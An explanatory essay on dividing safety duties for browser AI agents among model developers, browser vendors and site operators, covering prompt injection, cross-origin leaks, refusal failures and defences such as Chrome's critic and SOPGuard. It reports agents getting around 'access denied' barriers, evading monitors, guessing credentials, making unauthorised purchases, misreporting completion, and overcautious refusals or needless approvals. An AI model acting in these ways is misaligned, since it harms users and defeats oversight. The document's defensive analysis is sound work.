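# Dividing safety responsibility for AI agents among model developers, browser vendors and site operators

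## How an agent's action passes through several companies' software

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out steps towards a goal that a person has set. On the web, these steps include opening pages, filling in forms and pressing buttons. Many agents work inside an agentic browser, which lets an AI model act on pages, often in accounts the user is already logged in to. Google's version is a Chrome feature called auto browse. It came only with Google's more expensive AI subscriptions until December 2026, when Google opened it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India, as McNeal reported in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (2026). The Google executive who announced the change had used the feature to fill in a school lottery form of more than ten pages.

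The same software can also spend money, post in the user's name and delete files. A dangerous action is one that can cause serious or irreversible harm to the user or others, such as a payment, a deletion or an account takeover. A gate is a check that can stop or hold an action before it takes effect. Gates could sit in several places because several companies own the software that turns a typed request into a paid order.

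The model developer trains the AI model that decides what the agent does next. There are few such developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The browser vendor provides the browser, extension or hosted browser that carries out the agent's clicks, typing and navigation. The site operator runs the website or online service on which the action takes effect. At work there may also be a deployer, an organisation that sets up an agent for its staff or customers and chooses its tools and permissions. Around the model sits the harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools and carries out or refuses the actions it proposes. The model developer writes the harness in some products and the browser vendor does in others, so the division between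 "the model" and "the browser" is only approximate.

### One reorder, step by step

Suppose a user is logged in to an online pet shop and asks an agentic browser to reorder last month's dog food. Google promoted auto browse on Android phones with a similar task, in which an agent finds a pet product on Chewy, an American retailer, according to Android Central's *Gemini's auto-browse in Chrome is finally here for Android*.

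Different browser agents work in much the same way. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which software attached to the browser sends the model a description of the current page, receives an action back, carries it out, and then either stops or repeats the process. Companies that build agents rarely write a browser from scratch, since a modern browser has millions of lines of code. They attach the loop to an existing browser, either as an extension or through the automation tools that programmers already use to control browsers.

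In Chrome, the user reads a plan of the task and clicks to approve it before the loop starts, according to Google's help page for the feature, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Because the plan is a forecast, it can name the shop and the product but cannot list every button the agent will encounter.

The loop then begins with the shop's order history open in a tab. The harness converts the page into something the model can process, such as its text and a list of its buttons, or a screenshot. Whoever wrote the harness can withhold material at this step, such as invisible text or the contents of other tabs. Chrome aims to ask the user before the agent goes to sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. The shop also affects this step, because it decides what its pages contain, and shops publish reviews by strangers. A review could carry a prompt injection,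 which is text planted in a page, message or file that the agent reads as an instruction. It might say that every order must first have its delivery address changed. A human shopper would ignore this, but a language model receives the review and the user's request together as text. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, describes the failure to tell data from instructions as a fundamental limitation of such models.

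The page description now goes to the model, which often runs on the model developer's servers, and the model returns a proposal to click the button marked "Buy again". The proposal is only text, so no money has been spent yet. The model developer can stop it in two ways. It can train the model to refuse certain requests or to ask first, and it can run separate filters over what enters and leaves the model. However, the developer knows the shop only through what the harness sends, and sites may use the same "Buy again" label for a button that puts the dog food in a basket and one that charges a stored card at once.

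When the proposal comes back, the harness turns it into a real click, and this is the last point at which software on the user's side can pause the order. Google says Gemini may ask the user to take over when finalising a financial transaction, accepting terms of service or creating an account. Before submitting a web form, sending a message or modifying the user's data, Gemini aims to show a confirmation prompt, which asks the user to approve the action. The software can pause a purchase only if it recognises the click as a purchase. Google doesn't guarantee either safeguard, and the same help page lists completing a purchase without permission among the mistakes the agent could make.

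The browser's same-origin policy, a protection older than agents, only partly limits what an agent can do with data from different sites. The policy stops code on a page from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. An origin is the combination of scheme (such as "https"), host name and port number that browsers use to tell sites apart. If the pet shop's page contains a malicious script, that script cannot read the user's email in the next tab. But Auto browse works across the user's open tabs, and once a harness has passed both the email and the shop's page to the model, the model can copy text from the email into a form on the shop's page without either site breaking the policy. Google says that it confines the agent to websites and actions relevant to the task, partly to protect data on unrelated sites. Trail of Bits examined several agentic browsers, which it did not name,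 and found the separation between sites inadequate.

After the click, the browser sends a request to the shop's server, where the site operator's software takes over. The request carries a cookie, a small piece of data that the server issued at login and uses to recognise the customer. Trail of Bits reports that agentic browsers automatically reuse these cookies when the agent makes a request. The shop therefore receives what looks like an order from a logged-in customer. It has probably not been told otherwise, because most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed do not by default disclose to third parties that they are AI. Even without knowing who clicked, the shop can ask for the password again, send a one-time code to the customer's phone, cap the size of an order, or hold an unusual one for review. It can also cancel an order after accepting it, which neither the model developer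 nor the browser vendor can do.

Payment brings in companies that have no part in the loop. The shop passes the stored card details to a payment processor, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines the charge. The bank can block a charge that looks odd given the amount, the merchant and the customer's spending habits, but it does not know that the user asked for one bag and the agent ordered ten. Some firms want agents to buy through a purpose-built channel instead of through buttons made for people. The Decoder reported that Google developed one such framework, the Universal Commerce Protocol, with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target. It is designed to handle product search, purchases and customer service.

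Finally, the shop returns a confirmation page, the harness sends a description of it to the model, and the loop ends if the model's output marks the task as complete. Google warns that the agent may report a task as done when it is not. A user who believes such a report has no reason to check the order until the parcel arrives.

### One company in two roles, or two companies in one

A single company can fill more than one of the roles of model developer, browser vendor and site operator. Google, for example, trains Gemini and makes Chrome, so when Chrome's auto browse feature handles the dog food order, everything up to the request to the shop happens within one company. Google can compare what the model proposed with what the browser is about to do without negotiating access with another company. It can also supply the machine the browser runs on. Gemini Spark, another of Google's agents,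 can work through the user's own Chrome or through a remote browser, and the choice changes which gates apply. In the user's own Chrome, the agent can reach every site where the user has signed in, so it skips the pet shop's login page. In the remote browser, that page is a gate again, because the task stops whenever a site asks for a login and waits for the user to log in.

Perplexity, an AI search company, has built its products with its own browser, Comet, and other companies' models. When it launched an agent service named Perplexity Computer in early 2026, the core model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with models from Google, OpenAI and xAI in supporting parts, according to The Decoder. The line-up has probably changed since. By September, users needed credits for the Computer service to have Comet control the browser for them, as Cubbins reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet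 subscribers another huge reason* (2026), which ties the two products together. Comet was still in use in late November, when two users sued Perplexity over how the browser handled the addresses of pages they visited; Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026) notes that no court has tested their allegations. If a Comet user reorders dog food, Perplexity's software may carry out a click that another company's model chose. The model's maker has no direct view of the shop, and Perplexity did not train the model it relies on.

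OpenAI has tried more than one arrangement. It used to offer a whole browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which it scheduled to stop working on 9 August 2026; OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the product is gone. The company now steers users to its desktop app, which has a built-in browser, and recommends its Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing profile or signed-in sessions, according to 9to5Mac. In October 2026 OpenAI let that extension operate the user's open tabs. It can fill in forms, send messages and download files, typically on pages where the user is already signed in, as Rijo reported in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (2026). Both OpenAI, which wrote the extension that issues the clicks, and Google, which wrote the browser that receives them, fit the description of browser vendor. A rule that "the browser vendor" must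 hold every payment would leave open which of them has to do it.

Combining parts from different makers also creates faults that neither maker would have produced alone. Ukani and colleagues point out that the companies modifying browsers to build agents often lack browser expertise, and that a small choice of version or setting can undo a protection users rely on. They tested eight agents and found 30 privacy vulnerabilities, at least one in each. They compared each agent with the ordinary browser underneath it, so they counted only the risks that the agent had added. Their tests covered privacy, not purchases or deletions, but the mechanism is general. A safeguard that its original maker tested can stop working after another company rebuilds the software around it.

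### Three meanings of "responsible"

If the agent orders ten bags of dog food instead of one, asking who is responsible can mean asking who could have stopped the order, who had a duty to stop it, or who pays for the nine extra bags. People debating agents switch between these questions, but answering one does not settle the others.

Google's help page for auto browse covers who can stop an action, who should watch for problems, and who bears the consequences. It describes the gates already mentioned, which let Chrome hold an action or hand it to the user. It also calls monitoring by the user "the most important way to protect against risk" and says Google's safeguards "aren't intended to replace your monitoring". Finally, it tells users "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including unexpected purchases. The company with the strongest technical means of stopping the order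 therefore assigns much of the watching, and by its own wording the consequences, to a user who delegated the task to avoid watching it. This division can be defended on the grounds that the user knows best how much dog food to order and that Google promises no more than it can deliver. But the defence has to rest on an argument about duty, because ability alone would place more of the responsibility on Google. Whether a court would hold the user responsible on the basis of Google's wording is a separate question of legal liability.

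A company can also be responsible in one sense but not another. The pet shop could hold every order for a day, yet few people would say it has a duty to, given how the delay would affect customers who intended their orders. The bank may end up refunding a charge that it could not have recognised as a mistake. Ability does limit duty, since there is little point in obliging a company to catch what its software cannot detect. Whether a company that can stop an action ought to do so depends on how often it would be right, how much harm its false alarms would do, and whether someone else could do the job better. Who pays can also affect both ability and duty, because a company that expects to pay for bad orders has a reason to build checks it would otherwise have left to others.

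There are five competing views on who should check a dangerous action. The first places the main duty on the model developer, because the model proposes every action and a handful of companies supply the models for nearly all agents. The second places it on the browser vendor, whose software carries out each click and can hold it whatever the model has proposed. The third is that site operators should decide what agents may do on their services, since that is where an order or a deletion takes effect. The fourth is that users and deploying organisations should answer for what they delegate, because they choose the task, the tools and the permissions. The fifth divides the work by layer, so that each party guards the part it controls. Anthropic sets out a four-layer scheme of this kind.

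## The case for making the model developer responsible

A browser or a website can only react to an action the model has already proposed. If a review on the pet shop's page carries a planted instruction to change the delivery address, the browser can ask the user to confirm and the shop can ask for a password. Whether the agent tries to change the address depends largely on how the developer trained the model. A company that rents a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can add instructions and filters, but it can rarely change what the model tends to do when nothing external stops it. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download and retrain them.

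The argument is stronger because nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed depend on three model families. A single improvement in training can therefore reach dozens of products without their makers having to coordinate, while a fix in one browser protects only that browser's users. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5 model resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor in coding, computer use and browsing.

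Controls set by browser vendors and site operators also work better if the model does not look for a way around them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this in simulated office work, where the agent meets a barrier such as an "access denied" error. GPT-6 Astra looked for another way to finish the job in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally surround the model. Even so, a site operator gains little by blocking a deletion if the agent finds another way to delete the file. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI calls alignment, or getting a model to act as intended, its "primary lever" against such behaviour.

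### What a developer can do

Refusal training is the oldest of the developer's tools. People or another AI model score the model's answers, and training adjusts the model towards answers that score well, including refusals of malicious requests. This guards against a user who wants to commit fraud or stalk someone. It does little to protect someone ordering dog food, because the request is harmless and the danger lies in one of the steps the agent takes to carry it out. Refusal training can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, it reported that the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than the previous version but also turned away more legitimate ones.

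For harmless requests that could go wrong, developers train models to stop and ask. Anthropic says in a post on building trustworthy agents that it constructs ambiguous situations in training and rewards Claude for pausing instead of assuming. In research on how people use its agents, the company found that Claude checks in with the user roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. Anthropic reads this as a sign that the training works, but more frequent pauses on harder tasks don't show that Claude pauses before the dangerous step. For example, an agent ordering dog food could ask several questions about the brand without checking the delivery address.

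An agent that pauses too often defeats its purpose, and how often it should pause depends on the work. Anthropic therefore gives its customers some control over this. Anthropic's guide for companies that build on its current model, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, lists agents that "ask for approvals they don't need" as a problem customers may see. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic suggested an instruction customers could paste in, telling the model to pause only for destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, or input that only the user can give.

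Developers train models against prompt injection by attacking them and fixing the weaknesses they find. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an AI system that OpenAI trained to look for injection weaknesses in its former browser. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In the company's own tests, the share of planted instructions that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. A developer can also hold a product back until its test results improve. Anthropic cited its progress on injection when it moved its Chrome extension from a research preview to a wider beta.

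Monitoring can catch problems that training fails to prevent. Requests to a hosted model pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can look for patterns across many customers. If an attacker sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes, each browser vendor or site operator may see only a few of the agents that read it. OpenAI now monitors all external Astra traffic that involves tool use, and says this takes significant computing power. Such monitors read, among other things, the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. But OpenAI also found that Astra reveals less in that reasoning than its predecessor did, and that the model sometimes got past the company's internal monitors in tests designed to provoke evasion.

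Developers can also use contracts to restrict what customers do with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the company's Usage Policy as a list of prohibited uses together with requirements that customers must meet in high-risk and other specific scenarios. Anthropic also uses the policy to guide its testing, where it expects Claude to refuse malicious coding requests that violate the policy, such as requests to write malware or software for secretly monitoring someone. However, a contract cannot block an agent's harmful action. It gives the developer grounds to cut off a customer afterward, if monitoring has detected the harm. It also does not prevent mistakes by an honest customer's agent.

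Developers publish reports called system cards with new models, which help other companies judge what they are buying, but the quality of these reports has varied. VentureBeat pointed out that Anthropic broke down its prompt injection results by type of agent, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 did not and Google's card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute success rates for attacks. Anthropic has complained that there is no rigorous, standard way to compare agents on prompt injection. By September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting results on a shared benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which has partly addressed the problem.

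### BrowserART: refusals that did not carry over

One round of training can protect every product only if what a model learns in one setting carries over to others. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, using BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for browser agents. In 47 of the tasks, the agent had to write something harmful and send or post it. In the other 53, the harm came from the agent's actions on a site, such as repeatedly guessing a stranger's password or clicking an advertisement many times to defraud the advertiser. The researchers built 40 imitation websites for 77 of the tasks to avoid harming anyone. The rest needed the real internet, and a person watched those runs.

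Researchers gave the same 100 harmful requests to eight models, first as chatbots and then as browser agents, and counted how often each model attempted the harm, whether or not it succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-4o went along with 12% of the requests as a chatbot and attempted 74% as a browser agent, even when asked plainly. When the researchers rewrote the refused requests to get past the model's training, its total as an agent rose to 98%. OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 13 tasks when asked plainly and 63 after rewriting. Claude 3 Opus was the most resistant, attempting 11 tasks when asked plainly and 40 after rewriting. GPT-4o also judged most of the tasks. It made errors in both directions, but the researchers did not think these were large enough to change the overall findings.

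It is less certain why refusals failed to carry over. Kumar and colleagues tested whether the cause was the length of an agent's input, which includes whole web pages. When they put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) before the chat requests, only Google's Gemini became noticeably more compliant. Giving the chatbots dummy tools for sending emails or posting did not explain the gap either. Their remaining hypothesis was that developers had trained refusal on short chats, with few examples of agents at work. Some of the logs fit that explanation. Several agents wrote "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request" and then went on clicking, as though they had learned only the wording of a refusal.

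The result still bears on who should be responsible, though all eight models are long out of date. The flaw came from training, so only the developers could fix it at the source. But Kumar and colleagues doubted that a developer could foresee every use of an agent before releasing a model. They concluded that safety should not be left solely to model developers and policymakers, because the people who build agents are closer to the specific risks.

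### Refusal and injection resistance in 2026

Developers now directly measure how often their agents refuse harmful tasks. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a set of 112 malicious tasks on a simulated computer, covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Without outside safeguards, the model refused 85.71% of them. The slightly older Opus 5 refused 93.75%, so a newer model is not always safer. In BrowserART, Claude 3 Opus attempted 11 of 100 harmful tasks when asked plainly. This result falls between those of the two newer models, but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

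Progress is clearer in resisting injections. For browser use, Anthropic built 110 scenarios in which the agent would always encounter a planted instruction, and gave the attacker ten attempts at each. It ran them both with the safeguards off and with "auto mode", which scans incoming content for injections and uses a separate classifier to vet actions before they run.

| Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Scenarios breached, safeguards off | Scenarios breached, auto mode |
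|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 1 |

The zeros are impressive, but they only measure resistance to attacks that already existed. Professional attackers developed these injections against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on later models. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security. In July, The Decoder reported that Opus 5 let through no attacks in 129 browser scenarios, whereas the September attacks breached seven scenarios with safeguards off. The new attacks, the missing safeguards or both may explain the difference.

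Attackers succeed much more often when they can practise, at least in coding. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1 without injection safeguards, 56.87% of its attempts succeeded, and that fell to 12.80% when Anthropic added its scan of incoming content. Real attackers seldom get to practise on the exact target, and Anthropic treats the result as a stress test.

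The zeros also depend on software outside the model. Auto mode comes with Anthropic's own products that connect to Chrome. Another company that uses Fable 5.1 in its own browser gets the training, but may have to build the surrounding checks itself. Users also don't always get Fable 5.1, because an older Claude model answers when one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as possibly about cyberattacks or biology. Of the 29 browser attacks that succeeded with safeguards off, 21 came through such substitutions. Anthropic's measure against one danger had left an opening for another, and no browser vendor or site operator could have closed it.

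Gray Swan's shared benchmark gives the best evidence of how much the choice of developer matters. It tests coding, tool use and computer use, with attacks that try to make agents leak data, destroy files or spend money. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once was 1.0% against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% against most of the other non-Anthropic models in Anthropic's comparison. OpenAI reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a nearly identical set of attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies tested with different safeguards, so small gaps mean little, but a gap as large as that between 1% and 53% does matter. A deployer who picks the more vulnerable model would need very good controls elsewhere to make up for it.

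Faults a developer introduces in training can spread as widely as improvements. While training Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that some of its practice environments had inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that related shortcuts had carried over to environments that didn't reward them. The company removed the faulty environments from later training runs. A site operator can lock an account when an agent tries passwords, but cannot find out why the agent tries them.

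These figures are for the release before Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### What the model cannot see

The main objection to making the model developer responsible is that even a perfectly trained model would work with partial information. Deleting a folder is harmless if it holds test files and disastrous if it holds the only copy of a company's accounts, and the two folders can look the same on the screen. The model may have no way to check whether a backup exists, what the user's employer allows, or whether an order for ten bags of dog food is a mistake or a kennel's weekly supply. The developer knows even less, because it trained the model months before anyone set the task. Better training also does not supply a permission model. Eriksen, one of the researchers whom Fortune (2025) interviewed about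 AI browsers, objected that users hand their own powers to software built without "strong isolation or a clear permission model".

Developers reply that a model can learn to recognize when it lacks information. Anthropic gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap, and Claude, which has no information about the cap, asks whether to look up the company's policy before trying again. This works when something shows the model that it lacks information, as the rejection did, but the delete button on the wrong folder gives no such sign.

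Another reply is that whoever sets up the agent can tell the model the rules. OpenAI trains Astra to follow a confirmation policy, which is written instructions on when to stop for the user's approval, such as before a purchase. In tests with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions 38.0% of the time without the policy and 7.4% with it. Astra's rate was 6.8% without it and 4.3% with it. Giving the older model a page of instructions therefore reduced unauthorised transactions nearly as much as a new generation of training did. Astra leaked data between 4% and 5% of the time with or without the policy.

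That result supports the developers' critics as much as the developers. The developer has to make the model disposed to obey the policy, but somebody else can write the policy or leave it out. Instructions also have a weakness, because a model can seldom check what it reads. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. The model can judge whether a claim in the conversation that the finance director has approved a payment sounds plausible, while the company's payment system could look up the approval.

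Anthropic says that training and monitoring do not guarantee safety, and that customers should think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent. This is reasonable up to a point, since the customer is the one who connects the agent to its accounts folder. But the customer bases that decision on what the developer has published about the model, and it can learn little about the risk to its own accounts from an attack success rate averaged over 110 test scenarios.

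## The case for making the browser vendor responsible

A model developer can report how often its model withstands attacks on average, but the browser can block a specific click, such as one on a shop's page where the user is signed in. Every click, keystroke and page load in an agentic browser runs through the vendor's code. The browser also stores the cookies, and often the passwords, that let an agent act as the user. Most importantly, the vendor can write rules in ordinary program code, which apply the same way no matter how persuasive the text on a page is.

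*Building Browser Agents* (2025), which draws on experience with agents in production, argues that the model's judgement alone is unlikely to protect a person's signed-in accounts, and that even a 1% failure rate is too high when the agent can reach financial or communication services. One malicious review may reach thousands of agents, so a defence that fails once in a hundred tries will produce victims. Code that won't open a bank's site until the user agrees can have bugs, but the wording of a review can't persuade it to skip that step.

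Browser vendors also have a record of protecting users from malicious sites. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist quoted in a University of Washington news release, recalls that just visiting a bad site in the 1990s could expose a user to attack, whereas people can now open almost any page safely. Vendors achieved much of this by limiting what any site's code could do, through measures such as the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. They didn't need to get every site operator to behave first.

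Google makes this argument for its own browser. In *Future Mode Part 2*, a post for business customers, Berschadski (2026) calls Chrome "the enforcement mechanism" for human approval of high-stakes actions. Google sells a business edition of Chrome with extra controls, so it profits if customers agree. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) acknowledge in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that Google has also explained its design more fully than most of its rivals.

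### The checks in Chrome

Google published that design in December 2025, seven weeks before it launched auto browse on 28 January (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) assumes that the planner, the Gemini model that reads pages and chooses the next action, is "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection. Google trains the planner to resist known attacks and adds further checks in case it fails. Some of these checks are fixed rules and others depend on a model's judgement.

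The simplest fixed rule is a list of sensitive sites, such as those that handle banking or personal medical information. Before the agent opens a site on the list, Chrome asks the user for confirmation. The wording on a page can't affect this check, because Chrome looks only at the address. But the rule doesn't cover sites that Google has left off the list, and Google is unlikely to include a pet shop that stores the user's payment card.

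Sign-in has a similar safeguard. Google Password Manager supplies the password after the user gives permission, and the model has no direct access to stored passwords, so a planted instruction can't make it reveal one. The user can also allow Gemini to sign in automatically on particular sites, which Google lists on a settings page, and that permission lasts until the user removes it.

A third fixed rule covers web addresses that the model composes, because an address can carry data. If an agent opens a page on an attacker's site whose address ends in the user's name, the attacker learns the name from the request alone. Chrome therefore restricts such addresses to known, public ones. Trail of Bits used this kind of leak against the browsers it tested, in one case by having the agent open made-up subdomains of Wikipedia that contained the stolen data. A check for known addresses ought to catch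 those subdomains.

Chrome uses both a fixed rule and a model's judgement to control which sites the agent may use. In the full design, Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each task. The agent may receive content from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on read-writable ones. If a user asks the agent to add a recipe's ingredients to a supermarket basket, it needs only to read the recipe site but has to act on the supermarket's. Neither list should include the user's bank, open in another tab, or the unrelated origin of an advertisement embedded in the recipe page. Chrome would therefore withhold the advertisement from the model, along with any instruction planted in it.

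Ordinary code can enforce these lists, but a model helps decide what goes on them. When the planner wants to open a new origin, a second model judges whether that origin is relevant to the task. This second model doesn't receive untrusted page content, which makes it hard for an attacker to address it directly. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that Google hasn't made clear how Chrome determines relevance or how well the method resists malicious input. Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable list, which limited where the agent could act but didn't apply the planned limit on what it could read.

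The model that judges new origins is a variant of what Google calls the User Alignment Critic. The critic, also built with Gemini, checks each action the planner proposes against the user's stated goal. It receives only metadata about the action and none of the unfiltered page. Suppose the user is ordering dog food, and a review on the pet shop's page leads the planner to propose opening the user's email. The critic receives this proposal without the review's text and can veto it. The planner then gets feedback and tries another plan, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures.

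Withholding the page makes the critic harder to deceive but also gives it less information. Changing a delivery address is a normal part of shopping, and metadata may not show that the new address came from a stranger's review. The critic and the planner are both Gemini models, so they may share some weaknesses.

Another model, a classifier, scans each page for prompt injection while the planner works and blocks actions based on content it classifies as a deliberate attack. Parker concedes that the classifier can't flag everything.

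The confirmations before purchases, payments and messages also depend on the software's judgement, because it has to recognise these actions. Parker wrote that the agent "will try to pause" before them. By August 2026 Berschadski was putting it more firmly, saying that auto browse "intentionally stops" before submitting a financial transaction, but Google's help page still doesn't guarantee this. The confirmation before spending money at an ordinary shop is therefore among Chrome's weakest safeguards, while the strongest control access to bank sites and stored passwords.

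Most of what Berschadski adds to the December design is for employers. A company can apply to agents the same data-loss rules that stop staff from sending confidential material to outside services. An agent also can't open or export data that the employee using it has no right to. Chrome's history now marks pages that the agent opened in the background, which helps someone reconstruct a mistake but doesn't prevent it. The August post repeats that Chrome confines agents to relevant origins but doesn't state whether Chrome now enforces the read-only list.

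Google tests these defenses with automated attacks on the agent and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for a serious breach. But neither post gives a success rate for attacks. Anthropic publishes such rates for Claude, so a deployer can learn more about how often Anthropic's model fails than how often Chrome's critic does.

### How other agentic browsers compare

Other vendors set different limits on their agents. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent lists confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, Perplexity's Comet carried on by itself once the user had started a task, without approval gates like those in OpenAI's agent. They also found no published safety evaluation of Comet as an agent, no outside testing, and no documented containment other than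 its defence against prompt injection.

| Product | What it gates | How | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome auto browse (Google) | Listed sensitive sites, sign-in, purchases, messages, web forms | Fixed list and password permission; otherwise confirmation or handover when the software recognises the action | Parker and Google, December 2025 to July 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High-impact actions, certain sites, disallowed tasks | Confirmation, compulsory supervision, refusal | OpenAI, September 2026 |
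| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | Sensitive sites such as banks; reading other tabs | Blocks the sites entirely; asks before reading other tabs | Roesner and Kohlbrenner, early 2026 |
| Comet (Perplexity) | Typing into password fields | Did not do so in tests; no approval gates once a task had begun | Roesner and Kohlbrenner, early 2026; Staufer and colleagues, end of 2025 |
| Edge with Copilot (Microsoft) | All clicks and typing | Assistant did not act on pages, but read other tabs without asking | Roesner and Kohlbrenner, early 2026 |
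| Brave Leo (Brave) | All clicks and typing; reading other tabs | Assistant did not act on pages and asked before reading other tabs | Roesner and Kohlbrenner, early 2026 |

The rows for Edge and Brave describe assistants that could answer questions about pages but not operate them. This restricts an assistant much more than any confirmation prompt does, but also makes it much less useful. Microsoft and Brave, like Perplexity, may have changed their browsers since. Opera also makes an agentic browser, Neon, which Staufer and colleagues mention for vulnerabilities similar to Comet's, arising from the same problem of handling untrusted pages.

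A vendor can also drop a fixed rule when it changes products. OpenAI said the agent in its Atlas browser, which has since closed, could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. The Chrome extension that the company now recommends can download files.

### Tests of whether browsers keep sites apart

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested the stable versions of seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They built harmless web pages on two domains and embedded a page from one domain in a page from the other, the way advertisements are often embedded. They then asked each agent to summarise the page, type into it or follow instructions written on it. In an ordinary browser, the same-origin policy would keep the outer page's code from reading the embedded page.

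Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Comet gave their agents the embedded content. Brave, Edge and Firefox did not. The researchers then carried out a complete theft on Atlas. A malicious page contained instructions for the agent to include the embedded content in its summary and enter the summary in a form that automatically sent it to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, so a malicious advertisement could have stolen text from the page around it.

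The other three products met the conditions for the same attack, but their models refused the simple injections that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried. They hadn't set out to write sophisticated ones, so the refusals are little evidence of how the models would handle a determined attacker. The researchers concluded that the same-origin policy in these products had become only as strong as the model's resistance to injection. This complicates the case for making the browser vendor responsible, because a protection that used to depend on the browser's own code now depended on the model's training. The finding on Chrome is consistent with Google's statement that its first version did not yet restrict what the agent could read.

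Roesner and Kohlbrenner warned users particularly about Claude for Chrome. The extension had access to every site, so it could run its own code inside any page and read passwords displayed as dots. They tested it well before Anthropic made it generally available. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on securing agentic browsers, dates that release to August 2026. Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the findings, but OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection.

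*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later measured how often such leaks occur. The researchers imitated ten kinds of private page, such as a bank account or an inbox, and five kinds of page where strangers can post or collect text, such as Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, the agent did an ordinary task with private data, then visited a second page containing a planted instruction to reveal that data. They counted a leak only if exactly the targeted data appeared on the second page. They ran each of the 50 pairings three times on the commercial browsers. Their results add up to leaks in 99 of 150 runs with Atlas and 92 of 150 with Comet when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

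Wang and colleagues also built a defence, SOPGuard, into an open-source browser called BrowserOS. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin, and the label carries over to any text the model produces from that material. Before the agent writes text to a page, the browser compares the text's labels with the page's origin, and if they differ, it stops and asks the user. Without the defence, BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 leaked data to the imitation Google Forms in every run for nine of the ten kinds of private page. With SOPGuard, the leak rate across the benchmark fell to zero. Tasks took between 2% and 6% longer, and the agent completed about as many as before.

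This is the best evidence for giving the job to the browser vendor, since a rule in the browser stopped attacks that the model had fallen for. However, the researchers tested their own defence on their own benchmark, and the added running time does not show how many questions a user would face in a normal week. The rule also covers only data that moves between sites. If a review on the pet shop's page persuades the agent to change the delivery address on the same site, both pages have the same origin, so their labels match and the rule does not stop the change. Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack of this kind on Instagram. After the user received a malicious direct message and asked for a summary, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages. If the agent had a tool for using the site, it could pass them on through Instagram's own chat.

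Trail of Bits recommends a stricter origin rule. An agent that has read material from one site would be allowed to send requests only to that site, and an agent that has read material from several could send none, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model's output. This would prevent most leaks between sites, but it would also stop an agent from reading a recipe on one site and filling a basket on another, which is Google's example of why agents have to work across sites.

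### Older protections and new detectors

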